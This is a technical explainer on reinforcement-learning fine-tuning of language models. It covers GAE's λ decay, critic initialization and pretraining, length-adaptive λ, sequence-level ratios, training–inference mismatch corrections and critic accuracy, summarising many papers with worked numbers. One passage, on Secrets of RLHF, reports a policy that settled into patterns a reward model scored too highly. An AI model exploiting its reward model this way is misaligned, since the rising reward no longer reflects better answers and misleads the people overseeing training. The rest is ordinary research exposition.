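Let $R$ be the reward at the last token, and leave out the KL penalty. For a token $n$ steps before the last one, GAE computes the advantage

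$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{n}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

The first two terms add up to a weighted average of the actual reward and the critic's later predictions. The reward has weight $\lambda^n$, and the predictions have a combined weight of $1-\lambda^n$.

| Steps to the end | Reward's weight at λ = 0.95 | At λ = 0.99 | At λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
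| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.0003 |

At λ = 0.95, the first token of a 48-token summary still gets 9% of the reward directly. For a token a thousand tokens from the end, that share is practically zero. About 64% of the weight in its advantage estimate is on the critic's predictions for the next 20 tokens, and 95% is on those for the next 60.

The weak signal from the distant reward does no harm if the critic is accurate. When the policy makes an algebra mistake in its third line, the predicted reward drops there, and the tokens containing the mistake get a negative advantage even without the distant reward. If the critic is inaccurate, however, the policy learns to write whatever raises the predicted reward over the next few dozen tokens, because the actual outcome has too little weight to correct it.

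Standard PPO also trains the critic on a weakened signal. The critic's target at each token is the advantage plus its old prediction, which leaves only the first two terms of the formula. Far from the end, the target therefore consists almost entirely of the critic's later predictions. At λ = 0.95, the average look-ahead is about 20 tokens, so a critic that learned each position separately would need about 400 rounds of updates to carry a reward back through 8,000 tokens. A neural network can be faster because it generalizes between positions, but it can spread errors in the same way. Yuan and colleagues add that training is less stable when the target changes with the critic's predictions than when it is fixed.

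Such a critic can look well trained. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) measured how much of the variation in the target its critic's predictions explained. With a target built at λ = 0.99, the figure quickly approached 100% because the target was made largely of the critic's own predictions, yet training remained unstable.

### A critic that starts out wrong

Reward model training uses only the model's scores for finished responses. Yuan and colleagues found that its outputs at earlier tokens tend to be lower the less complete the response is. A critic should instead predict the policy's eventual reward from any point in the response. A strong policy may have a 90% chance of answering correctly before it has written a word, but a critic initialized from a reward model starts with a low prediction and raises it as the response gets longer. GAE treats each rise as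 an improvement, so it credits tokens merely because more tokens follow them.

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly whether it writes four tokens or eight. The reward is 1 in both cases, so every true advantage is zero. The copied critic's value estimate starts at 0.2 and rises steadily until the end of the response. With λ = 0.95, the numbers are as follows.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
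|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short response: prediction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | | | |
| Short response: advantage | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.20 | | | | |
| Long response: prediction | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Long response: advantage | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

All the advantages are too high, and the earliest are the most inflated because they sum more false improvements than later ones. Yuan and colleagues saw this link between position and advantage in their runs. The first token of the short response also has a higher advantage than the first token of the long one, because the critic's prediction climbs faster when the end is near. The policy therefore becomes more likely to open its responses the way short ones do. The difference is much larger over realistic lengths. If the prediction climbs from 0.2 to 1 over 100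 tokens, the first token's advantage is 0.16, and over 1,000 tokens it is 0.016.

In Yuan's runs, a program computed the reward from the final answer alone, so the reward did not favor short responses. The advantages were therefore the likely cause of the responses getting shorter.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) explain changes in length differently in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that when λ is below 1, PPO's averaged loss favours longer responses after negative rewards and shorter ones after positive rewards. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it could not solve, its responses grew as the loss fell. Yuan's model probably got most of its competition problems wrong at first, so by this account its responses should have grown, but their length collapsed. The collapse disappeared once Yuan's team corrected the critic, which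 is good evidence that the critic caused it.

### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues call their method value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. Before reinforcement learning starts, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic to predict the rewards those responses receive. The critic's error first drops quickly as its predictions move into the right range. It then falls more slowly, and Yuan and colleagues believe this is when the critic learns which tokens make success more likely.

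The second repair uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. With λ = 1, the critic's target at every token is the final reward, which does not shrink with distance from the end. The policy keeps a lower λ because noise disrupts its updates more than it disrupts the critic, which fits an average over many responses. If the critic's one-step errors are uncorrelated and equally large, the advantage 8,000 tokens from the end has about 780 times as much variance at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.95.

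Does it bias the policy's update to use a critic trained with a different λ? The policy gradient averages $\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$ over sampled tokens. The last term of the advantage, $V(s_t)$, depends only on the text before the token, so its average contribution is

$$V(s_t)\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid s_t)=V(s_t)\,\nabla\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid s_t)=V(s_t)\,\nabla 1=0$$

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states that the gradient is unbiased at λ = 1 however bad the critic is, and below 1 if the critic is perfectly fitted. Yuan and colleagues conclude more broadly that any critic can be used without adding bias. This holds for $V(s_t)$, but when λ is below 1, errors in the later predictions $V(s_{t+k})$ do not cancel, because those predictions depend on which token the policy chose.

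In the trace, the first token has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in both responses at λ = 1. This is wrong by the same amount for both, so on average it favours neither. At λ = 0.95, the advantage is 0.74 in the short response and 0.67 in the long one. This gap remains on average and pushes the policy towards the short response.

Using separate values of λ for the policy and the critic therefore adds no bias of its own. Any bias arises because the policy's λ is below 1 and the critic makes errors, and training the critic on actual rewards should reduce those errors.

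### What the repairs achieved

Yuan and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to write its reasoning before its answer. They then trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. They tested it mainly on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. They used context lengths of roughly 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, which limit how much text the model can handle at once.

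| Method | Context length | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8k | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 8k | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO | 8k | 41.9 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 16k | 38.9 | 70.0 |
| VC-PPO | 16k | 48.8 | 73.3 |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares PPO at 8k with VC-PPO at 16k. With both at 8k, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9, which is still very large, so part of the reported gain comes from giving the model more room to reason. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was limited to AIME, whose problems resembled most of the training data. On science questions and programming contests, the two methods scored about the same at 16k.

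With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the team then varied the policy's λ at 8k. Pass@1 on AIME was 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. At 0.95, a token 1,000 steps from the end received almost none of the reward directly, but the policy did well with a pretrained critic that had learned from undiminished rewards. The fading in the policy's own advantages was therefore not enough to cause the failure, which depended on the state of the critic.

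Yuan and colleagues also report a score of 29.4 in a row labeled VC-PPO without separate values of λ. Its AIME results are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so both networks appear to have used λ = 1. If so, the result shows that a lower λ helped the policy, but not what happens when the critic learns from decayed rewards.

The length of the critic's pretraining also affected the model's score. After 100 steps of training, the model scored 20.6 with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1 with 100 steps and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that 150 steps of pretraining overfitted the critic. Their tables include no run that skipped pretraining but kept the separate λs.

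Other teams confirm that the usual λ is a poor choice, but disagree about how close to 1 the policy's λ should be. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in a test on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly as well at λ = 1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes two projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL, in which ordinary PPO trained well with λ = 1. Fatemi and colleagues, however, report unstable training at λ = 1 and argue that the critic's errors at each step can add up in proportion to the response's length. That is a worst case, because at λ = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only its error at the current token.

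The best λ may lie in a range that most comparisons skip. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888 for the policy on reasoning puzzles with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. At that maximum length, about 40% of the reward still reaches the first token. This setting clearly beat λ = 1, although the two values differ by just over 0.0001.

### Adapting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ cannot give short and long responses the same balance between the reward and the critic. At 0.999, a 100-token answer depends almost entirely on the observed reward, while the beginning of an 8,000-token answer depends almost entirely on the critic. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore choose the policy's λ separately for each response. The GAE weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 tokens at λ = 0.95 whatever the length. Yue and colleagues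 make this sum proportional to the number of tokens $H$ in the response:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha H\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

They set α to 0.05, which gives λ = 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 (the old default) for 400 tokens, and 0.998 for 10,000 tokens. The formula works only when αH is greater than 1, which at this setting means responses of more than 20 tokens.

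Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out what this does to the first token, where the reward's weight is smallest. In a long response it approaches

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}\Big)^{H}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

This no longer depends on the length, but it depends heavily on α.

| α | Used by | λ for 10,000 tokens | Reward's weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
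| 0.05 | Yue and colleagues | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

With Yue's setting, the training signal for early tokens therefore still comes almost entirely from the critic, but tokens nearer the end receive more of the reward directly. In a response of 10,000 tokens, a token 500 steps from the end gets 37% of the reward directly, compared with less than one part in a hundred billion at λ = 0.95. The signal for earlier tokens draws on the critic's predictions over the next several hundred tokens, rather than the few dozen it would use with the fixed λ.

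VAPO combines this rule with both of VC-PPO's repairs and four further changes. Yue and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-32B without fine-tuning the model on written solutions, again with an automatic answer checker. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem, then removed one change at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
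| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without one of the four other changes | 46 to 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The full method peaked at 60 to 61 in each of three runs. Without critic pretraining but with the other repairs in place, responses collapsed as they did under ordinary PPO. Yuan's tables lack this comparison. Yue and colleagues attribute the fall to 33 to fading rewards, so the critic probably did share the policy's lower λ in that run.

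These drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes must depend on one another and the drops can't be read as separate contributions. VAPO also beat DAPO, a descendant of GRPO that scored 50, by ten points, but it borrowed some of DAPO's techniques and added a loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers. The lead is therefore weak evidence about the critic's own effect, and whether a critic is worth the resources it uses is a separate question.

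Qi and colleagues tested the λ settings more cleanly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should teach it to solve nearly all of them. Raising the critic's λ from 0.99 to 1 while keeping the policy's at 0.99 made training steadier and faster. With the critic's λ at 1, the model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed policy λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on new AIME problems soon declined. A policy λ of 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. These runs replaced PPO's clip with a limit on the change in a token's probability, because ordinary PPO had collapsed even at λ = 1, which showed that repairing the critic does not fix the policy update.

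How much pretraining a critic needs seems to depend on how it is initialized and how much data there is. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from pretraining the critic on their small problem set. Venkatraman and colleagues initialized theirs as a copy of the policy with a new output layer. This avoids a reward model's tendency to give unfinished text low scores, but the critic has to learn to predict rewards from scratch. Hou and colleagues, whose method was used to train the open model GLM-5.2, call this cold start a major bottleneck and greatly increased the amount of pretraining data. *Li²SAO* (2026) builds on their method but omits the pretraining, and the resulting errors in the advantages become its central problem.

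### Would a learned reward fade too?

The decay does not depend on using a program to check the answers. The formula needs only a reward at the last token, which is also where a reward model trained on human preferences gives its score. At λ = 0.95, the first token of a 300-token chat reply gets only about two ten-millionths of the score directly. PPO has nevertheless worked for ordinary chat, which suggests that the critic often carries the signal well enough over such lengths. The initialization problem also arises naturally in RLHF, because a reward model is always available, and the InstructGPT team, among others, initialized the critic from it.

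A learned reward could still change how these faults appear. Singhal and colleagues found that PPO made responses longer when the reward model favoured length, and that preference could hide a critic's push towards short ones. The KL penalty, which Yuan's team switched off, applies to each token at full strength, while a distant reward affects the token only through the critic. If the critic is poor, the early part of a long response may therefore stay close to the reference model even where departing from it would raise the reward by more than the penalty.

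The nearest available test comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, using another language model to score each response against a written list of criteria for that prompt. A critic-based method with separate λs and a length-adaptive λ learned from these scores, though it ended slightly below the group-based method. Qi's full recipe, which also kept the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards and left the advantages unnormalized, learned faster than both. All the critics in this test had the repaired λ settings, so we can't tell from it how much damage the usual settings would have done. *Length Value Model* (2026) mentions DVPO, which pretrains a critic on preference data, then keeps it frozen while the policy trains. This is close to Yuan's first repair, except that a frozen critic can't adapt as the policy changes.

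None of these experiments tests PPO with the repairs removed one at a time, on long responses and with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Such a test would also need new human judgements of the results, because a better critic also passes the reward model's mistakes on to the policy.

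## Why can the policy update itself fail over long responses?

Repairing the critic does not always prevent a collapse. Qi, Zhou and Lee saw ordinary PPO collapse even at λ = 1 and had to replace the clip. The remaining weakness is the probability ratio, which PPO uses to correct for learning from responses that a slightly different model generated. It makes this correction one token at a time, although the reward applies to the whole response.

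### One ratio per token, one product per response

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the exact weight for an old response of $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

If each of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product of the ratios is about 22,000. PPO weights each token's term by that token's own ratio, here 1.001, and never computes the product. For a 300-token chat reply, the product would be only 1.35, so leaving it out matters much less.

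Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, show when the shortcut is valid. Write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the deviations are small,

$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

and the gradient of the sum is the token-by-token gradient. With $\delta_t=0.001$, ten tokens give 1.01005 exactly and 1.01 by the approximation. Ten thousand tokens give 22,000 and 11.

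The exact product of the token ratios is hardly usable either, because its variance grows with response length. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. It is about $e^{-0.0001\,T}$ of the batch size, or 90% at 1,000 tokens, 37% at 10,000 and 0.005% at 100,000. A few responses with very large weights would then determine the update.

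PPO's clip limits the policy update much less than it seems to. It acts on each token's ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, so its weight never goes above 1.2. A token with a negative advantage has no upper limit, so one that has become five times as likely since sampling enters the update with a weight of 5. The clip also doesn't limit the product of the ratios over a whole response. If every token in a 100-token response reaches a ratio of 1.2, the response becomes more than 80 million times as likely. Even after the clip removes a token's own gradient, updates from other tokens can push its probability further, because all tokens share the same network.

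### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Most current systems use one program to write responses and another to compute gradients. An inference engine such as vLLM generates text quickly, token by token, and a training engine such as Megatron processes the finished text in parallel. Both load the same weights, but they round differently and add numbers in a different order. Writing $\mu$ for the inference engine's probabilities, Zheng and colleagues split the full ratio into two factors:

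$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{k_t,\ \text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{\rho_t,\ \text{staleness}}$$

Developers usually recompute the old probabilities in the training engine, so PPO's ratio contains only $\rho_t$. This ratio equals 1 before the first gradient step, so the data look on-policy even though the inference engine sampled them from a different distribution. The gap between the two engines' probabilities is small on average, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that it can reach 1.0 for extreme tokens, with one engine giving a token a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

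These problems are worse in mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference that would barely matter in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, can make the router choose a different expert and so change the output substantially. Staleness has the same effect. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 48-layer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts active for the same response changed after a single gradient update.

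### A single ratio for the response

The Qwen team argued that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole response, and replaced the token ratios with a single one. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantages and uses

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

GSPO weights each response by the geometric mean of its token ratios. It clips whole responses, and its developers set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. A well-rewarded response in which every ratio is 1.001 therefore drops out of the update, although each token is far inside GRPO's range. GSPO's weight still doesn't correct exactly for the change in the policy. A 10,000-token response at the upper limit has become about 55 times as likely, but its weight is 1.0004.

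The team trained the 30-billion-parameter model on tasks with long responses and made four updates per batch. GSPO did better than GRPO on competition maths and programming with the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. GRPO also needed a workaround called routing replay, which stores the experts chosen for a response and reuses them during the update. GSPO didn't need this, perhaps because fluctuations in individual token probabilities largely average out over a response.

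It is less clear that the benefit comes from the new weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes runs of GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with and without the weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. With limits as tight as the Qwen team's, most weights are so close to 1 that removing them should change little, so the benefit may come from discarding whole responses that have drifted too far. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that such conservative clipping can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a whole reasoning trace as one unit and so can't distinguish between its segments.

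### Reweighting or dropping mismatched tokens

GSPO addresses staleness. To correct the mismatch between engines, one can multiply each token's term by $k_t$, but a few extreme values then dominate. Truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Feng Yao's team proposed for this purpose in 2025, caps the weight at a constant $C$:

$$\min(k_t,\,C)$$

IcePop, from the Ling team at Inclusion AI (2025), drops any token outside a fixed interval and leaves the other weights alone:

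$$k_t\,\mathbf{1}\{\alpha\le k_t\le\beta\}$$

Sequence-level masking multiplies the ratios over the whole response and discards the response if the product exceeds $C$. For a response of three tokens, with invented ratios, the methods give these weights:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token ratio $k_t$ | 6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| TIS, C = 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| IcePop, interval 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
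| Sequence masking, C = 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The Qwen team's later paper gives the clearest evidence that some correction is necessary. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 maths problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They generated text in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit to make the mismatch large. With one update per batch, so no data was stale, a plain policy gradient with TIS at C = 5 was stable and performed best. Training quickly collapsed without the correction.

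They then split each batch into two, four or eight updates. TIS alone was no longer enough, and with two or four updates, training collapsed early if either clipping or routing replay was left out. Reusing the training engine's expert choices worked better with two updates, while reusing the inference engine's choices worked better with four or eight, when the data was more stale. Replay also forces the policy to use experts it would no longer select, and with one update per batch it brought no benefit. *PR2* (2026) adds that the stored choices go out of date after a few updates, and proposes predicting how they will change.

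A fixed cap treats equal disagreements between the engines unequally, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show. Let $p$ be the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ the difference between the two engines' log-odds. Then

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If the odds differ by a factor of three, the ratio is 1.2 for a token with $p=0.9$ and 2.8 for one with $p=0.1$, so a cap of 2 affects only the second. Yu and colleagues measured $\varepsilon$ on a mixture-of-experts model and found that its spread hardly depended on the token's probability. They therefore cap the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where λ is a threshold unrelated to the λ in GAE. At λ = 1, the caps for the two tokens are 1.1 and 1.9, and both ratios exceed them.

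In their data, the exact ratio's extreme values made their bound on the gradient's noise more than twenty times as large as with no correction. The new cap gave the highest average over five maths benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they trained, but it needed a minimum width. Without one, the cap for near-certain tokens came so close to 1 that rounding in the stored probabilities triggered it, and the average score fell from 34.8 to 29.0.

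### Higher numerical precision

All these corrections try to compensate for the mismatch. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead reduced it by changing the number format. Training usually uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of values but stores only 7 bits of the fraction. The older FP16 format stores 10. The next number each format can represent after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so rounding errors are smaller in FP16 and the engines' results differ less. Over whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

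To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues used 1,460 maths problems that a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20 to 80% of its attempts. In BF16, GRPO's accuracy on them peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. GSPO lasted longer than TIS, although it doesn't use the inference engine's probabilities. Sequence-level masking stayed stable but learned slowly and stopped at 95%. In FP16, a simple policy gradient with exact response weights reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. On new problems from AIME 2024, the FP16 policy gradient scored 39%, compared with 34% for sequence-level masking in BF16.

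FP16 also made training more stable in tests with a dense 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Generating text in 32-bit precision while training in BF16 worked too, but generation took nearly three times as long. FP16's drawback is its much narrower range. At full precision it can't represent positive numbers below about 0.00006, so gradients need rescaling to keep small ones from rounding to zero. Its largest value is about 65,000, which some numbers in very large models might exceed. Teams that generate text in 8-bit precision to save time will still need a correction.

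### What causes the collapse?

In July 2025 the Qwen team argued that GRPO's objective was itself "ill-posed". They wrote that a single sampled token can't correct a whole next-token distribution, so the token ratios add noise that accumulates over the response. By December, a paper with the same lead author treated token ratios as a valid approximation when mismatch and staleness are small. The FP16 results favour the later view, since GRPO with token ratios trained well once the engines' token probabilities closely matched.

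Precision, which Qi and colleagues call the root cause, explains only part of the evidence. In the Qwen experiments, mismatch alone caused a collapse when there was one update per batch. With more updates per batch, runs that corrected for the mismatch but did not clip also collapsed, so staleness can cause a collapse too.

Li, Zhou and Lan separated the two causes in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on number puzzles, with either an 8-bit sampler that always had the latest weights or a 16-bit sampler that kept its initial weights. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles. Training with neither problem reached 46.5%.

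| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO's clip | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| TIS and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering removes a bias that arises when tokens are sampled from a distribution $\mu$ other than the policy $\pi$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero over tokens drawn from $\pi$, but it is $-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ over tokens drawn from $\mu$. The resulting bias pulls the policy towards $\mu$ when the expected advantage is positive and pushes it away when the expected advantage is negative.

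Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to a feedback loop. Rounding errors stay about the same size during training, so they bias each update by a similar amount. Staleness grows as the policy is updated, and the bias it causes makes the next update worse. TIS breaks this loop only while its importance weights remain fairly even. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. Their remedy is to clip against the model weights that generated the responses, and to give the sampler new model weights once the effective sample size falls that low.

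The clip in the table failed on stale samples because it measured each update from the policy just before the current batch, not from the much older policy that generated the samples. Earlier experiments by Marek and Ryabinin had found that PPO's clip still works when samples are stale, and Li and colleagues attribute the different results to this choice of reference policy. Other work from 2026 that they review also adapts the trust region, the range within which an update counts as safe. One method lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, and another tightens one side of the clip as samples get older.

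Li and colleagues claim that rounding errors stay constant, but in the FP16 study the mismatch grew before each collapse. Both observations may be right, because Li and colleagues kept their runs short to avoid collapses. If so, a growing mismatch between the engines would be a useful warning sign.

### Early experience with PPO

Two years before this debate, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University looked for warning signs in RLHF that uses a critic and a learned reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF*, they trained 7-billion-parameter chat models with ordinary PPO. The training loss converged and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly. The warning signs were longer responses, higher KL divergence from the reference model, and lower perplexity, which means that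 the policy had become more certain of each token.

Zheng and colleagues compared many settings and combined the best ones as PPO-max. It normalizes and clips rewards using their running mean and variance, adds a KL penalty to each token, pretrains the critic, limits the size of gradients and of changes in the critic's predictions, and keeps only a small store of old responses. Clipping rewards or advantages alone only delayed the collapse. Lasting stability required a penalty on KL divergence or on low entropy, and they preferred the KL penalty because the entropy term was very sensitive to its settings. PPO-max ran stably for 10,000 steps, though they acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than for the best final model. The collapse they prevented was mainly overoptimization, so PPO-max is not guaranteed to prevent ratio errors over thousands of tokens.

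Conversely, the experiments above with GSPO, TIS, masking and FP16 used no critic, and most relied on automatic answer checkers. FP16 and TIS should carry over to PPO most easily, because they change the probabilities or their weights and do not depend on how the algorithm computes advantages. The Qwen team describes a variant of GSPO that keeps the shared ratio but allows a different advantage for each token, which a critic could supply.

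A critic could help with the mismatch. The bias that score centering removes is proportional to the expected advantage at each point in the response. GRPO's advantage compares the whole response with its group, so that expectation is positive once the policy is on the way to a correct answer and negative after a mistake. An accurate critic's predictions would account for both, so the expected advantage would be near zero. But an inaccurate critic's error would remain in the update, because the prediction $V(s_t)$ cancels only when the tokens come from the policy being trained. Li and colleagues' runs don't test this, because even those labeled PPO use group averages instead of a critic.

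## When is PPO's critic worth keeping?

GRPO saves the compute and memory needed to train and store PPO's critic, but it gives every token in a response the same advantage. With an accurate critic, PPO can give more credit to the tokens that raised the chance of success. Researchers disagree about how accurate critics are, and recent experiments suggest that how much a critic helps also depends on the number of responses used in each update.

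### What a critic adds

Suppose a policy solves a maths problem half the time. Each response restates the problem, picks one of two methods and works it through. One method always leads to the right answer and the other never does. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the tokens of a successful response get these advantages:

| Part of the response | Group average | Accurate critic, λ = 1 | Accurate critic, λ = 0 |
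|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Choosing the method | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Working it through | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The signs are reversed in a failed response, so the undeserved credit that the group average gives the restatement cancels out over many responses. But in a small batch, one wording may by chance appear mostly in successful responses, and the policy then learns to prefer it even though it didn't help.

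At λ = 1, an accurate critic removes the noise that a response's choice of method adds to the advantage estimates of later tokens. At λ = 0, it also removes this noise from the estimates of earlier tokens, but wrong predictions by the critic bias the estimates. A critic can therefore help PPO learn more from each response, as an alternative to sampling more responses.

### How well do critics judge partial solutions?

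In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. They measured the true value of a partial solution by having the policy continue it 256 times and counting the successes. The larger model's critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising and vice versa. Even late in training, only about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. For most of training, the critic did about as well as chance at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same point.

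The critics looked well trained by a common measure, explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in rewards. They could do this without being able to tell a good next step from a bad one if most of that variance comes from some problems being easier than others. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, so a critic can predict rewards well just from how hard the problem is.

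VinePPO replaces the critic with extra samples. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value of that point. If three of the nine succeed from the start of a step and eight of nine succeed from its end, every token in the step gets an advantage of 5/9, or about 0.56. The value estimates are unbiased but noisy. They were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90% of the time. When the true value is near one half, however, nine samples come that close at most about a quarter of the time, so most of the accurate estimates must be for partial solutions that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

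VinePPO had the highest test accuracy of all the methods on both sets of problems, ahead of PPO and GRPO. With the smaller model, it matched PPO's best result in 9 times fewer updates and a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. With the larger model, it needed 2.8 times fewer updates and two thirds of the time, although each update took twice as long. It also saved the 112 GB of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer occupy. Because the team kept all the other settings they had tuned for PPO, the gain is good evidence that better credit assignment helps.

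The method takes a lot of compute for long responses, because they have more steps to branch from and more text to generate from each one. The number of extra tokens grows roughly with the square of the response's length. With four continuations every 120 tokens, a response of 2,048 tokens needs about 70,000 extra tokens, and one of 8,192 needs about 1.1 million.

### Larger critics and critics that reason

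A larger critic may not solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had about the same error, and that at every size the error varied sharply with the random seed. They pretrained the critics to predict the success of a frozen 8-billion-parameter policy, as VC-PPO does before training starts. They tuned each size and trained it with ten seeds, then tested the critics on 14,190 partial solutions, using 16 continuations of each to estimate its true value.

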